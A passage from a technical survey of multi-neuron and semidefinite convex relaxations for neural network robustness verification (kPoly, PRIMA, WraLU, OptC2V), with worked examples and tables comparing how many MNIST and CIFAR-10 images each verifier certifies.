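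The code is public as part of ERAN, a collection of verifiers from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich. According to its documentation, the linear and integer programming solvers are not sound under floating-point arithmetic, although the rest of the analysis is. A kPoly certificate that depends on these solvers is therefore slightly weaker than one from DeepPoly alone. The solvers also run with time limits, so the results depend on processor speed.

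### Results in 2019

One experiment measured the effect of k on the output bounds of an MNIST network called 9×200. (Müller and colleagues later renamed it 8×200, because it has only eight hidden layers.) Singh and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.015 and computed the volume of the box that contains all ten logits:

| Group size | Volume of the output box | Typical width of one logit's range |
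|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 29 |
| k = 2 | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 5.9 |
| k = 3 | 3.0 × 10⁵ | 3.5 |

The volume shrinks by a factor of nearly nine million from k = 1 to k = 2. The factor is this large because the box has ten dimensions, and the reductions in width multiply. The last column gives the tenth root of the volume, which is the width each range would have if all ten were equal. By this measure, the ranges become about five times narrower from k = 1 to k = 2, and narrower by a further factor of 1.7 from k = 2 to k = 3.

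The main experiment compared how many images kPoly, DeepPoly and RefineZono certified. RefineZono is an earlier verifier that improves zonotope bounds with linear and integer programming. For each network, Singh and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images, excluding those the network misclassified. In the table, "relaxation" covers any training that minimises a computed upper bound on the loss. The upper limit is the largest number of images that any verifier could certify, as listed by the SRI Lab.

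| Network | Training | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | Ordinary | 160 | 312 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | Ordinary | 182 | 304 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | Ordinary | 292 | 341 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | Ordinary | 259 | 316 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | Ordinary | 158 | 179 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig | Relaxation | 711 | 648 | 736 | 804 |
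| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | Adversarial | 359 | 347 | 399 | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | Adversarial | 421 | 305 | 459 | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | Relaxation | 243 | 243 | 245 | 253 |

kPoly certified the most images on every network. On the five networks with ordinary training it certified between 187 and 282 more than DeepPoly, but on the four robustly trained ones it added only 2 to 40. Much of this difference arises because DeepPoly leaves fewer images undecided on robustly trained networks. On the MNIST ConvSmall network, kPoly certified 189 of the 588 images between DeepPoly's result and the upper limit, or 32%. On the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network it certified 40 of 123, which is 33%. The share was lower on the other three robustly trained networks, between 20% and 27%.

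kPoly also applied a weaker form of the method to the larger networks. On both ConvBig networks, it used plain triangles for the first three ReLU layers and groups of five, approximated by triples, for the rest. On the ConvSmall networks and the ResNet, it used triangles for the first layer and chose k for the others so that it computed at most 500 hulls for groups of three.

DeepPoly took between 0.3 and 43 seconds per image, and kPoly took between 40 and 477. Singh and colleagues write that kPoly is faster than RefineZono on all networks, but in their table kPoly averaged 91 seconds on the ResNet and RefineZono averaged 27.

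### How much comes from the joint constraints

k-ReLU explains only part of kPoly's gain over DeepPoly. kPoly also uses an LP solver, which can exploit both lower edges of each triangle, and it recomputes the pre-activation bounds on the fully connected networks. For the second ReLU layer of those networks, it does this with MILP, which represents each ReLU exactly. All of these improvements contribute to the difference on the 9×200 network, where kPoly verifies 506 images and DeepPoly verifies 259. The comparison with RefineZono, which verifies 316, is somewhat fairer because RefineZono also uses both LP and MILP.

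A smaller test on the MNIST ConvSmall network isolates the effect of the joint constraints better, because kPoly did not use MILP there. Of the first 100 images, kPoly certified 20 with triangles alone and 35 with k-ReLU. It averaged 9 seconds per image with triangles alone, while the full method averaged 477 seconds per image over the whole image set.

Singh and colleagues describe the triangle version as equivalent to the method of Salman and colleagues. But LP-ALL, which reaches the single-neuron barrier, also solves linear programs for the bounds of every hidden neuron, while kPoly kept DeepPoly's bounds on this network. The triangle result may therefore be somewhat below what the barrier allows. The test shows that joint constraints help when everything else stays the same, but single-neuron methods might still be able to verify some of the 15 additional images.

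Conference reviewers of the paper by Singh and colleagues raised similar concerns about an earlier draft. One reviewer asked for comparisons with pure linear programming and pure MILP methods, since kPoly combines the two. Another criticised the small networks and the lack of total running times, and pointed to earlier work that had handled a network with 107,496 hidden units. The published version includes a ResNet of that size and reports average times per image. It still has no MILP baseline, and its only comparison with plain triangles on certified images is the test on 100 images.

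One reviewer called the division into groups and the choice of P, both of which the theory leaves open, arbitrary. Another asked for an explanation of how the general definition leads to the constraint 2h₁ + 2h₂ − a₁ − a₂ ≤ 2 in the example. The same reviewer noted that the draft certified only 45% of images on an MNIST network at radius 0.3 and 23% on a CIFAR-10 network at about 0.03, well below the best published results for networks trained to be certifiable. The figures are low partly because of the networks themselves, since a verifier can only certify images on which the network is robust.

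## Computing joint relaxations for larger networks

A joint relaxation takes a lot of computation for two reasons. For each group of k ReLUs, the verifier must compute the convex hull of up to 2ᵏ pieces. It must then solve a linear program containing the inequalities from every group. Since 2019, researchers have made the hulls thousands of times faster to compute, and solving the linear program now takes the most computation.

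Computing time and the number of inequalities both rise steeply with k, the number of ReLUs in a group. The group's hull lies in 2k dimensions, and the best exact algorithms take time roughly proportional to vᵏ, where v is the number of corners. In *ReLU Hull Approximation*, Ma, Li and Bai (2024) computed exact hulls for random polytopes of pre-activations. The average time was about a millisecond for two ReLUs, 0.4 seconds for three, and ten minutes for four. The average number of inequalities rose from 13 to 394 and then to 38,000, whereas four separate triangles have only 12 in total.

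### Many small groups that overlap

kPoly mostly used groups with no members in common. PRIMA, the verifier of Müller and colleagues, uses many overlapping groups instead. It sorts the unstable ReLUs by the size of their triangles, divides them into sets of typically 100, and forms groups of three within each set. Any two groups may share at most one ReLU.

A set of 100 ReLUs contains 161,700 triples. Under this rule PRIMA uses at most 1,650 of them, because each triple contains three of the 4,950 pairs and no pair can appear in more than one triple. A single ReLU can still belong to up to 49 triples.

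Overlapping groups capture more of the dependence between ReLUs than disjoint groups do. In the earlier example with |a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃| ≤ 2, the three overlapping pairs allowed a total output of up to 1.5 at the origin, while one pair and a triangle relaxation of the third ReLU would allow up to 2.

PRIMA chooses its groups of neurons without estimating how much each group's hull will tighten the relaxation. *Boosting Multi Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposes estimating the hull volume of every candidate group first, to avoid heavy computation on hulls that add nothing.

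### Adding one output at a time

kPoly builds each hull directly in 2k dimensions. PRIMA's split-bound-lift method adds the ReLU outputs one by one, so most of its hulls have fewer dimensions.

In the example network, the pre-activations fill the diamond |a₁| + |a₂| ≤ 2. The method cuts it at a₁ = 0 and then cuts each half at a₂ = 0. It first adds only h₂, which equals a₂ in the upper pieces and 0 in the lower ones. Taking the hull of the two pieces in each half gives an upper bound on h₂:

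2h₂ ≤ 2 + a₁ + a₂ where a₁ ≤ 0,

2h₂ ≤ 2 − a₁ + a₂ where a₁ ≥ 0.

The method then adds h₁, which is 0 in the first half and a₁ in the second. Both bounds become the same inequality, 2h₁ + 2h₂ − a₁ − a₂ ≤ 2, which is the joint constraint that proves y ≤ 4. The final hull, which joins the two halves, has four dimensions, and the two before it have three. A group of three ReLUs needs four hulls in four dimensions, two in five and one in six.

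### Approximate hulls that remain sound

Each of these steps merges two polytopes into their common hull. An inequality holds on the hull exactly when it holds on both polytopes. If the origin lies inside both, one can scale every inequality to the form c·z ≤ 1 and treat it as a point c. The inequalities that hold on one polytope then form a second polytope, its dual. The inequalities that hold on the hull form the intersection of the two duals, and the corners of this intersection are the inequalities that describe the hull. (Müller and colleagues use an extra coordinate to cover polytopes that do not surround the origin.)

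The standard algorithm, the double description method, intersects the duals by adding the constraints of one to the other, one at a time, and updating the full list of corners after each addition. The list can grow quadratically at every step, and therefore exponentially overall.

PRIMA's partial double description method adds all the constraints at once. It sorts the known corners of the first dual into those inside the second dual and those outside it. It then draws a line from each inside corner to each outside one and records the point where the line leaves the second dual. It repeats this with the two duals swapped, then combines the points and discards some that are probably redundant.

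This search can miss corners of the intersection, which makes the relaxation looser. The relaxation stays sound because every point the search finds lies in both duals and so represents an inequality that holds on the hull. Müller and colleagues prove that a merge is exact in up to three dimensions. Its worst-case time is linear in the number of corners and grows with the fourth power of the number of inequalities. A group of four ReLUs takes less than 50 milliseconds.

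### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

PRIMA also handles activation functions that are not piecewise linear. It splits a sigmoid or tanh at one point and encloses each part between an upper and a lower line, choosing the split that minimises the area between the lines. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Because the output can now lie anywhere between two lines, the number of corners doubles with each added output. Computing the exact hull for three such neurons can take minutes, while PRIMA's approximation takes about 10 milliseconds. For max pooling, PRIMA divides the input space into regions according to which input is largest.

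Müller and colleagues tested eight sigmoid and tanh networks on 100 MNIST images each. PRIMA certified between 14 and 34 more images per network than DeepPoly. The largest gain was from 18 to 52 images, on a tanh network with 900 neurons. DeepPoly took at most one second per image, while PRIMA took between 28 and 336 seconds. Joint constraints account for only part of the gain, because PRIMA also solved linear programs and recomputed the pre-activation bounds of the fully connected networks.

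PRIMA also bounded the output of a network with 107,032 neurons that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the average certified range was 16.5°, compared with 19.6° for bound propagation alone, according to an early draft by Müller and colleagues.

### Gains over kPoly

The table compares PRIMA with kPoly on the first 1,000 test images. The upper limit is the number of images for which Müller and colleagues found no counterexample. The table uses the new names for the fully connected networks, so 5×100 is the network previously called 6×100.

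| Network | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit | kPoly, seconds per image | PRIMA, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 441 | 510 | 842 | 307 | 159 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 369 | 428 | 820 | 171 | 301 |
| MNIST 8×200 | 506 | 612 | 911 | 464 | 395 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 347 | 640 | 733 | 477 | 51 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 736 | 775 | 790 | 40 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 399 | 458 | 481 | 86 | 16 |
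| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 459 | 482 | 550 | 346 | 128 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 245 | 248 | 248 | 91 | 1.9 |

The largest gain is on the MNIST ConvSmall network, where PRIMA certified 293 more images in about a ninth of the time. Better hulls are only one reason for such gains, because PRIMA also used MILP to represent some neurons exactly in the last one or two layers of the convolutional networks.

### Building the upper faces directly

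Ma and colleagues' method, WraLU, constructs joint constraints without merging polytopes. The lower faces of a ReLU hull are already known, since they come from h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, so WraLU only needs to construct the upper faces.

To find one, WraLU starts from an inequality that the group's pre-activations satisfy. In the example network, one such inequality is 2 + a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0. WraLU subtracts the largest multiple of h₁ that keeps the left-hand side non-negative at every corner of the diamond. The only corner with a positive h₁ is (2, 0), where the left-hand side is 4 and h₁ is 2, so the multiple is 2:

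2 + a₁ + a₂ − 2h₁ ≥ 0.

WraLU then does the same with h₂. The corner (0, 2) again allows a multiple of 2, and the result is

2 + a₁ + a₂ − 2h₁ − 2h₂ ≥ 0.

This is the joint constraint again, so WraLU also gives the exact maximum of 4. If WraLU can't subtract a positive multiple of h from an inequality without making it invalid, it subtracts a multiple of h − a, which is also never negative. The diamond's other three sides lead to the same joint constraint.

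WraLU is not always exact. Suppose two pre-activations, a₁ and a₂, fill the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3). WraLU then adds no constraints beyond those of the input triangle and the two separate ReLU triangles. At a₁ = a₂ = 0 with h₁ = 0, it allows h₂ to be as large as 3/4, while the exact hull allows only 2/3. Constructing the missing faces requires a negative multiple at one of the steps, but WraLU uses only nonnegative multiples.

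Ma and colleagues compared the methods on random polytopes. In the table, volumes are relative to the exact hull, and all figures are calculated from averages.

| Method | Volume, three ReLUs | Time, three ReLUs | Inequalities, three ReLUs | Time, four ReLUs | Inequalities, four ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 1 | 381 ms | 394 | 596 s | 38,000 |
| PRIMA's method | 4.1 | 1.1 ms | 53 | 21 ms | 282 |
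| WraLU | 2.1 | 0.36 ms | 39 | 0.76 ms | 80 |
| Separate triangles | 15 | 0.04 ms | 9 | 0.03 ms | 12 |

The volume comparison is somewhat unfair to PRIMA's method, which accepts only polytopes whose inequalities have coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues therefore first had to enclose each random polytope in a larger one of this kind. The number of inequalities WraLU produces also depends on its input. When the random polytopes had more sides, WraLU produced 93 inequalities for three ReLUs, compared with 52 for PRIMA's method.

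WraLU handled groups of up to eight ReLUs within 10 seconds, whereas PRIMA's implementation handles at most four. When WraLU replaced the original method inside PRIMA, the verifier certified about as many images and verification time fell by up to half. Computing the hulls was faster, and so was solving the linear programs, which had fewer constraints.

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) extends the approach to sigmoid, tanh, max pooling and other functions. Its tool, WraAct, approximates a curved function with functions that, like a ReLU, have two linear pieces. It handles up to eight input dimensions in 10 seconds. On a benchmark of 100 samples, WraAct verified over 40, compared with under 10 for single-neuron bounds, and it verified up to 20 more than PRIMA.

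### Joint bounds for a few chosen neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* reduces both computational burdens by selecting only two or three neurons at a time. To score each unstable neuron, it splits the neuron into its cases, derives linear bounds on the network's output in each case, and combines these bounds. The score is the width of the resulting output range. The method then picks the layer with the highest total score and selects its highest-scoring neurons. It can repeat this procedure up to ten times.

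The method avoids computing a convex hull by fixing the left-hand side of each joint inequality in advance and looking for the smallest valid constant for the right-hand side. The left-hand side is a sum of terms h − λa, each with a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, where λ is the slope of one of the neuron's bounding lines. Two neurons give four combinations of coefficients that involve both neurons, and three neurons give 20 that involve at least two.

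In the example network, the upper lines have slope ½, so one of these inequalities is

h₁ + h₂ − ½a₁ − ½a₂ ≤ d.

The separate triangle relaxations give d = 2. The method finds a smaller d by bounding the left-hand side separately for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. When both are active, the left-hand side equals ½(a₁ + a₂) = x₁, which is at most 1. In the other three cases it equals x₂, −x₂ or −x₁, which are also at most 1. So d = 1 is sound, and doubling the inequality gives the joint constraint of 2-ReLU. In a deeper network, the method finds each constant by gradient steps on a dual problem.

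The paper tests the method in Marabou, a verifier that combines bounds with case splitting. The joint bounds replace only Marabou's first round of bounding, and DeepPoly handles all later rounds. The tests use six MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. The table shows how many queries Marabou settled, by proof or counterexample, within a limit of 235 minutes per query. The "All neurons" setting applies the same kind of joint bound to nearly every unstable neuron, in groups of neighbours.

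| Activation functions | Queries | DeepPoly only | Chosen neurons | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

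Joint bounds for a few neurons settled 99 more queries than DeepPoly alone, but 65 of these were on a single network. Computing them for nearly all neurons was usually too slow, although it settled every query on the softmax network, where joint bounds for only a few neurons left seven unsettled.

The average time was 619 seconds with chosen neurons and 751 seconds with DeepPoly alone. These averages are hard to compare because each covers only the queries that its own method settled. DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy queries. The paper does not compare the method with PRIMA or k-ReLU, so its precision relative to theirs is unknown.

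### Group size, number of groups and solver time

Müller and colleagues measured how PRIMA's settings affect its results on the first 100 MNIST images with the 5×100 network. Nine of these images had known counterexamples and the network misclassified another, so no verifier could certify more than 90.

| Relaxation | Certified images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 21 | 2.6 |
| Groups of three, sets of 10 | 26 | 5.8 |
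| Groups of three, sets of 20 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Groups of three, sets of 20, sharing up to two ReLUs | 28 | 68 |
| Groups of four, sets of 20 | 28 | 54 |
| Groups of three, sets of 100 | 28 | 17 |
| Triangles, with recomputed pre-activation bounds | 27 | 24 |
| Groups of three, sets of 100, with recomputed bounds | 45 | 99 |

Groups of four took about eight times as long as groups of three and certified no additional images. Letting groups share two ReLUs did not help either. It allows all 1,140 triples in a set of 20, instead of at most 63, and made verification ten times slower.

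Recomputing the pre-activation bounds by linear programming helped much more, adding six verified images with triangles and 17 with joint constraints. Joint constraints benefit more because tighter bounds also shrink the polytope from which PRIMA computes each hull. Triangles with recomputed bounds come close to the single-neuron barrier, so the difference between their 27 images and the 45 with joint constraints is better evidence for joint constraints than kPoly's comparison with plain triangles. Using MILP for the second layer's bounds and for the last two layers raised the count to 60 and took 189 seconds per image.

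The number of groups PRIMA uses matters when it is small. On the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network, a random tenth of the usual groups gave only 37% of the usual improvement in the output bound. The choice of groups matters less, since random groups gave about 10% less improvement than the same number of PRIMA's own groups, and doubling the number of random groups made up the difference.

More groups also make the linear program larger. If each group of three adds about 50 inequalities, as in the tests of Ma and colleagues, then 1,650 groups add roughly 80,000, while triangle relaxations of the same 100 ReLUs need 300. Müller and colleagues identify their linear programming solver, which runs on CPUs, as the main bottleneck for large networks.

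Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on GPUs, on two networks, using 100 CIFAR-10 images for each. On the network with 6,244 neurons, PRIMA certified 57 images and β-CROWN certified 43. On the larger network, with 16,634 neurons, where solver speed matters more, PRIMA certified 43 and β-CROWN certified 46. They suggested combining joint constraints with GPU-based bounding, and later branch-and-bound verifiers such as MN-BaB did so.

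## Tighter relaxations that do not group ReLUs

k-ReLU gets past the single-neuron barrier by relaxing several ReLUs together. Two other kinds of relaxation get past it without forming groups. The first still handles one ReLU at a time, but it uses all of the neuron's inputs instead of only their weighted sum. The second, semidefinite relaxation, adds variables for the products of neuron values, which link the ReLUs of a layer to each other.

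### The hull over a neuron's inputs

The triangle relaxation bounds a ReLU's output h using only its pre-activation a, so it gives the same bounds for all inputs that produce the same a. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) drop a as a separate variable and relax the affine map and the ReLU together. For a neuron h = ReLU(w·x + b) with an interval for each input, they describe the convex hull of all the points (x, h). In later layers, x is the output of the previous layer. Anderson and colleagues had earlier described the same hull with one extra variable per neuron, as part of a mixed-integer encoding.

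The lower side of the hull is familiar: h ≥ 0 and h ≥ w·x + b. For the upper side, let sᵢ be the end of input i's interval at which wᵢxᵢ is smallest, and let tᵢ be the other end. For a set I of inputs, let p(I) be the pre-activation at the corner of the box where the inputs in I sit at sᵢ and all the others at tᵢ. Adding inputs to I lowers p(I). The hull has one upper inequality for each set I and further input j such that p(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when j joins I:

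h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ) + p(I)·(xⱼ − sⱼ)/(tⱼ − sⱼ),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. A neuron with d non-zero weights has at least d such inequalities and can have as many as ⌈d/2⌉ times the binomial coefficient "d choose ⌈d/2⌉". That is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten, and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

In the example network, the first neuron has p = 2 when I is empty, 0 when I contains one input, and −2 when it contains both. So I must contain exactly one input, and the last term vanishes because p(I) = 0. The second neuron works the same way, except that x₂ has a negative weight, so s₂ = 1. The upper inequalities are

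h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁,  h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂,

h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁,  h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

Bounding h₁ by 1 + x₂, one copy of h₂ by 1 − x₂ and the other copy by 1 + x₁ gives

y = h₁ + h₂ + h₂ ≤ 3 + x₁ ≤ 4,

which is the exact maximum. The triangle program reached 5 at the input (1, −1) by setting h₁ to 1, but there the new inequality h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ forces h₁ to be 0.

These inequalities also follow from the joint constraint of 2-ReLU, which implies h₁ ≤ ½a₁ + 1 − ½|a₂|. In terms of the inputs, the right-hand side is 1 + min(x₁, x₂). But 2-ReLU also limits the sum of the outputs. At the input (0, 0), it requires h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, while the multivariate relaxation allows both outputs to be 1. This difference happens not to affect the bound on y.

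### Finding a violated inequality

The upper side of the hull consists of flat pieces that pass through the graph at corners of the box. For the first neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners. On one side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂, the upper side is the plane 1 + x₂, which passes through the values at (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). On the other side, it is the plane 1 + x₁, which passes through the values at (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). With n inputs, the box splits into n! such regions, one for each order in which the inputs can be sorted, though many regions share an inequality.

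A solver therefore never has to list the inequalities. Given a point (x, h), it can find the strictest one by sorting:

1. For each input, compute the fraction (xᵢ − sᵢ)/(tᵢ − sᵢ), which is 0 at sᵢ and 1 at tᵢ.
2. Sort the inputs by this fraction, smallest first.
3. Add them to I in that order for as long as p(I) stays at least 0.
4. Take the first input that would make p(I) negative as j.

If h satisfies the resulting inequality, it satisfies all of them. Sorting n inputs takes time proportional to n log n, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that a weighted-median algorithm runs in time proportional to n.

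The paper illustrates this with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) on the unit square, at the point x = (0.6, 0.3). When I is empty, p is 0.5. The input x₂ has the smaller fraction, and adding it to I would lower p to −0.5, so I stays empty and j = 2. The inequality is then h ≤ 0.5x₂, which limits h to 0.15; the paper mistakenly gives 0.3. The triangle relaxation allows h up to 0.225, and the true output is 0.

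### Two meanings of "single-neuron"

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their relaxation a single-neuron relaxation, yet it gets past the single-neuron barrier. This does not contradict the theorems of Salman and colleagues, which cover only relaxations that bound a neuron's output h by functions of its pre-activation a. The newer relaxation also uses the neuron's separate inputs, as in the bound h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, which is not a function of a₁.

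The gap between the triangle and multivariate relaxations can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. If a neuron sums n inputs from [−1, 1], with n even, setting half of them to 1 and half to −1 gives a pre-activation of 0. At this point, the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to n/2, while the multivariate relaxation allows only the true output, 0, because it is exact at every corner of the input box.

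The natural network for the maximum computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Over the unit square, k-ReLU gives an upper bound of 1.5 on its output, while the multivariate relaxation gives the exact bound of 1, because it implies h ≤ 1 − x₂, where h is the ReLU's output. The multivariate relaxation is also exact on every other box, since the network's output is a linear function of x and h. The proof that no network computes the maximum with exact triangle bounds therefore does not carry over to this relaxation.

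By contrast, 2-ReLU is tighter on the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Each neuron has a single input, so the multivariate hull is the triangle, and the computed range is [−0.5, 0.5]. 2-ReLU gives exactly 0, so neither relaxation is always at least as tight as the other.

The multivariate relaxation also assumes that a neuron's inputs fill a box, which is rarely true after the first layer. Suppose the example network continued with the neuron ReLU(y − 5), which always outputs 0 because y is at most 4. Over the box where h₁ and h₂ each range over [0, 2], the upper inequalities only require the new neuron's output to be at most h₁/2 and at most h₂/2, so they allow an output of 0.5 when h₁ = h₂ = 1. A separate bound on the pre-activation shows that this neuron is inactive. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, warn that without such bounds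 the relaxation can be looser than the triangle, so they also keep the triangle's constraints.

### FastC2V and OptC2V

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on the relaxation. One of them, FastC2V, extends back-substitution. It starts with DeepPoly's lines, computes a bound, and records the input that attains it. A forward pass then computes the value the relaxation gave each neuron at that input. Wherever this value violates a multivariate inequality, FastC2V replaces the neuron's upper line with that inequality and repeats the back-substitution.

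In the example network, the first pass gives 5 at the input (1, −1), with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2. Only h₁ violates an inequality, h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Using it in the second pass gives

y ≤ (1 + x₂) + 2(½(x₁ − x₂) + 1) = 3 + x₁ ≤ 4.

OptC2V does the same with a linear program. It solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solves again, for three rounds.

The experiments used the same networks, radii and first 1,000 test images as the kPoly experiments. The "Triangle LP" method solves the triangle program for every hidden neuron, so its results show the limit set by the single-neuron barrier.

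| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | kPoly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
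| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

OptC2V certified between 161 and 257 more images than the triangle program on the five MNIST networks with ordinary training, and 25 to 28 more on the two robustly trained networks. This is cleaner evidence than kPoly's comparison with DeepPoly, because OptC2V and the triangle program differ only in the added inequalities. In the same table, kPoly without integer programming certified 105 more images than the triangle program on the MNIST ConvSmall network, so joint constraints do get past the barrier in practice.

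FastC2V certified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks, although it keeps only one upper line per neuron. De Palma and colleagues point out that this restriction could make it looser than the triangle program, and on ConvBig it did certify fewer images. It averaged between 5 and 57 seconds per image. OptC2V took between 55 seconds and almost an hour, which is 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle program. (The paper's text gives 2.7 as the maximum, which leaves out ConvBig.)

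### Solving the relaxation on a GPU

OptC2V spends most of its time solving linear programs on a CPU. De Palma and colleagues instead solve the dual on a GPU. This is difficult because the dual has one weight for each of exponentially many constraints.

The first solver, Active Set, starts with the weights of the triangle program and improves them by gradient steps. Periodically, it finds the most violated multivariate inequality for each neuron and adds a weight for it, which increases memory use. The second solver, Saddle Point, avoids this growth by storing only a few sums of the weights, from which it can compute everything it needs. This method requires a cap on the weights, which can loosen the bound.

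On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Active Set produced tighter bounds on average than a commercial solver that added one inequality per neuron, and it took about a twentieth of the time. De Palma and colleagues then used both kinds of bound in the same branch-and-bound verifier on 100 robustness properties per network, allowing an hour for each property.

| Network | Bounds | Average time | Average subproblems | Timed out |
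|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 3,172 ReLUs | Triangle | 827 s | 68,582 | 19% |
| Base, 3,172 ReLUs | Active Set | 422 s | 9,472 | 7% |
| Wide, 6,244 ReLUs | Triangle | 534 s | 35,877 | 12% |
| Wide, 6,244 ReLUs | Active Set | 170 s | 1,873 | 3% |
| Deep, 6,756 ReLUs | Triangle | 253 s | 9,347 | 4% |
| Deep, 6,756 ReLUs | Active Set | 227 s | 2,302 | 2% |

The Active Set runs in the table used 100 gradient steps per bound. Using 1,650 steps gave tighter bounds but made verification slower on all three networks, when both versions used the faster triangle bounds for easy subproblems.

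### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU also has an exact description in quadratic form:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h(h − a) = 0.

The equation makes h equal to 0 or a, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. Raghunathan and colleagues based a relaxation on this form in 2018. It collects 1 and all the network's values in a vector v and replaces the products vvᵀ with a matrix P of new variables. The equation becomes linear because h² and ha are entries of P. Requiring P to have rank one, as vvᵀ does, would keep the description exact, but that condition is not convex. The relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀPz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Optimising a linear function under this condition is a semidefinite program (SDP).

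The example network shows how the products in P couple the neurons. Let r = 2h − a, which equals |a| for a true ReLU. The quadratic equation implies r² = a², so

r₁² + r₂² = a₁² + a₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4.

The relaxation replaces these squares with separate variables, and positive semidefiniteness keeps each variable at least as large as the square it stands for. The computed values therefore satisfy (2h₁ − a₁)² + (2h₂ − a₂)² ≤ 4. The triangle relaxations only limit r₁ and r₂ to at most 2 each, so the pair (r₁, r₂) can lie anywhere in a square. The SDP reduces this square to a quarter of a disc, and 2-ReLU reduces it to the triangle r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2. Solving the full SDP gives an upper bound on y of about 4.14.

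The upper bounds for the three small networks compare as follows:

| Relaxation | Example network | max(x₁, x₂) on [0, 1]² | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2-ReLU | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Multivariate | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Basic SDP | 4.14 | 1.21 | 0.5 |
| True maximum | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The basic SDP improves on the triangle in the first two cases but is exact in none. One can tighten it by multiplying two valid linear inequalities and adding the product as a constraint on P. In the last network, h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x give h₁(h₂ − x) ≥ 0, and swapping the neurons gives h₂(h₁ − x) ≥ 0. Adding the two yields

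2h₁h₂ ≥ h₁x + h₂x = h₁² + h₂²,

so (h₁ − h₂)² ≤ 0, and the bound becomes exactly 0.

### Why SDPs cost more

The size of P grows with the square of the number of neurons. For a network with 784 inputs and 1,600 ReLUs, P has 2,385 rows and about 2.8 million distinct entries, while the triangle program needs at most 4,800 inequalities for the ReLUs. The semidefinite condition also couples all the entries. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that SDP methods remain too computationally demanding for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers and hardware. The computation required also prevents verifiers from using SDPs for the pre-activation bounds, on which precision in deep networks depends.

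A standard remedy replaces P with one smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers and requires neighbouring matrices to agree on the layer they share. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) extend this approach with variables that select the most dangerous wrong class, so a single SDP covers all wrong classes. Earlier methods solved a separate SDP for each. They also remove stable active neurons by substituting their affine formulas. This creates products between layers that no longer share a matrix, and replacing these products with linear bounds loses some precision.

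The method's results are mixed. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it certified 121 of 139 correctly classified images at a radius of 0.001 and averaged 35 minutes per image. Two earlier SDP methods each took more than 20 hours on the one image tested. On an MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer, the new method certified 71 of 100 images, against 56 for the earlier methods, partly because it could include more of the product constraints. But on an MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, it certified 25 of 96 images, against 41 for the earlier methods, and was slower than both. The simpler of the earlier methods was at least five times faster than the new one on both MNIST networks.

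### Propagating affine images

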